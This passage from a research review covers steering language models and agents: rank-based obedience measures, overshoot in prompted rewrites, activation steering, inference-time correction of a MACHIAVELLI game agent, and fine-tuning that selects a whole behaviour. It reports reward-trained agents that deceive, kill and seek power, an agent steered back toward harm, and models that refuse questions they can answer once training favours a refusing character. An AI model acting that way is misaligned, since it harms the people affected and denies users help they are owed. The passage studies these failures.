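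He and colleagues measured obedience with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. MOC scored a perfect 1.00 in both of its main tests, but the measure barely distinguished it from five separately trained models, which also scored 1.00, or Rewarded Soups, which averaged 0.98. Their hypervolumes differed much more, at 12.2 for MOC and 7.5 to 7.9 for the other two. MOC also kept its results in order for new weights between the trained ones.

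A model's scores can follow the order of the weights but vary too little to be useful. Karouzos and Aletras adapted MOC to their own training procedure and asked a model to rewrite comments so that they revealed less about the writer. Changing the weights moved the model's score for keeping the original wording by only 0.004 and its score for hiding personal details by 0.018. With one version of their own method, these scores moved by 0.055 and 0.117.

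### Overshoot and unrequested changes

Most people steer a language model with ordinary words, such as "make this much harder to read". Chang and colleagues tested how well 2025 models and their predecessors follow such requests, using 64 texts with 32 requests each. Each request called for changes to three of four measurable qualities (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), and the model was supposed to leave the fourth alone. They used one measure for changes of the wrong size and another for side effects.

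The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the qualities at random. Larger models made changes closer to the right size. Median miscalibration, which counts both overshoot and undershoot, fell from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.455 for one with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, so the typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

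The models link qualities that a user may want to separate, which is part of the problem. When asked for a text that is harder to read, the 70-billion-parameter model also made it more formal. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted reading difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to change in opposite directions.

More detailed instructions reduced miscalibration for the small model from 0.667 to 0.444 but left large side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest also helped, but doubling the number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.031 each time. Training with reinforcement learning worked better in a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, where it reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.119. Choosing the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model reduced it only to 0.210.

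Chang's team also report that training made the two qualities easier to control independently, because the gap in side effects between matching and opposing requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the gap closed mainly through worse results on matching requests, which were the easier ones. Orthogonality for matching requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while for opposing requests it barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

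Another technique, activation steering, adds a vector multiplied by a user-set strength to the network's activations as it generates text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) measures overshoot directly for this technique, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. As the strength increases, fewer responses show too little of the concept and more show too much, so the share of successful responses rises and then falls. The useful range of strengths also differs between methods. On two of the models, one method needed about 20 times the strength of another for a similar effect, so a strength that works for one method may not work for another.

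In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that this control often makes text less fluent. They also found activation steering far less effective on models trained to follow instructions than on their base versions. Prompting and fine-tuning worked well for adding a concept to a text but less well for removing one.

Combining several such vectors creates a further problem, because each changes the activations that the others act on. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) addresses this by training all the interventions while they are active together. Including the blend in training improved results, as it did with the adapters. When the model had to write in a requested language and show one of 14 behaviours, this method scored 82.5%, compared with 78.3% for training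 the interventions one after another, 72.4% for prompting and 49.6% for simply adding the vectors.

### Correcting a text-game agent from outside

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) adjusted a trained agent while it played, since its designer may not be able to retrain it. They used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player repeatedly chooses from a list of actions. Human annotations mark which actions involve deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. The team trained an agent to score points in each of ten games, then trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm on other games.

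At every choice, the program combines two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a).

The blended policy chooses each action with probability (1 − α)P_RL + αP_attribute. P_RL comes from the game-playing agent, and P_attribute gives more probability to actions that a classifier rates as less harmful. The user sets α from 0, which gives the original agent, to 1, which uses only the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the agent would attack with probability 0.9 and sneak past with probability 0.1, and the classifier's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. At α = 0.5, the probability of attacking is 0.475. Blending changes how likely the agent is to attack at each step, but it doesn't make the attack itself milder.

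The table shows game points as a percentage of the maximum, and harm on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 100. For the adjusted agents, the deception and killing columns each show an agent steered away from that one harm, and the other figures are averages over agents steered away from different harms.

| Agent | Points | Deception | Killing | All violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
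| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 142 | 162 | 162 | 164 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 79 | 101 | 100 | 96 |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 11.9 | 65 | 50 | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 98 | 102 | 106 | 106 |

The adjustment greatly reduces the targeted harm, but at α = 0.5 the agent loses almost half of its points, and at α = 1 it scores no better than random play. The formula may explain part of this loss. If three actions are equally harmless, the classifier gives each a probability of one third. At α = 0.5, the probability of the agent's preferred action could then fall from 0.9 to 0.62, even though no correction was needed.

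The agent in the last row was penalised for harmful actions during training. It commits only slightly more violations in total than the adjusted agent at α = 0.5, and it loses just two points. Mujtaba's team are right that their method can reduce harm further, especially a single chosen harm, but training seems to achieve most of the overall reduction with a far smaller loss of points. One likely reason is that a trained agent can plan a different route to its goal, while the outside correction only adjusts one choice at a time.

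A designer can apply the outside correction to a finished agent, change its strength at any time and target a different harm by using another classifier, whereas the artificial conscience is fixed once training ends. A policy trained with the harm weights as an input could in principle plan ahead and remain adjustable, but the experiments didn't include one.

Steering had side effects here too. Killing, physical harm and power-seeking tended to fall together, but deception and spying tended to rise as they fell. The team suggest this is because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. The correction also works in reverse. When the team steered the agent with the artificial conscience towards harm, its rates of deception, killing and intended harm rose close to those of the agent trained only for points.

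### When training selects a whole behaviour

Further training can also change behaviour in situations it never included. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models to show how. Each model approximates a mixture,

π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x),

where each πᵢ is a complete way of behaving that depends on the situation. Users don't set these weights. They are the probabilities with which the model adopts each behaviour, and training can change them.

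In the simplest experiment, every prompt is a multiple-choice question preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions are the same under both labels. The training data contains example answers written for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples from both, the model answered as each character about half the time.

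The team then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The model now answered almost every time as Alice, who refuses under label B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and fail under label A.

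A simple model explains the selection. If each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), training by gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the average reward of behaviour i in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0 and their weights are equal. The average is 0.3, so Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Nothing in the formula refers to label B, so Bob's ability to answer there can't save him.

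The same thing happened with 20 characters, each answering under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered under all three. Accuracy was about 60% on those labels and zero on the others. In another experiment, the labels were years and each character refused questions from after its cut-off. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

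These models are artificial, since the team deliberately tied each character's helpful and unhelpful behaviour together. Most of the experiments also used a small model and explicit labels. The basic result held for a 27-billion-parameter model and for two different sets of questions in place of the labels, though the team found it hard to make several such changes at once. The experiments show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often in ordinary training.

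They do suggest a risk for a policy cloned from mixed demonstrations, which can be a similar mixture. Suppose a designer clones the careful and reckless drivers from pooled recordings, then trains the car further for speed on straight roads. If the network has learned the two drivers as separate characters, this training could select the reckless one, and the car would then take bends recklessly too, even though the later training included no bends. A designer who trains a steerable policy further at one setting, or in one kind of situation, therefore needs to retest it at the other settings and in other situations.
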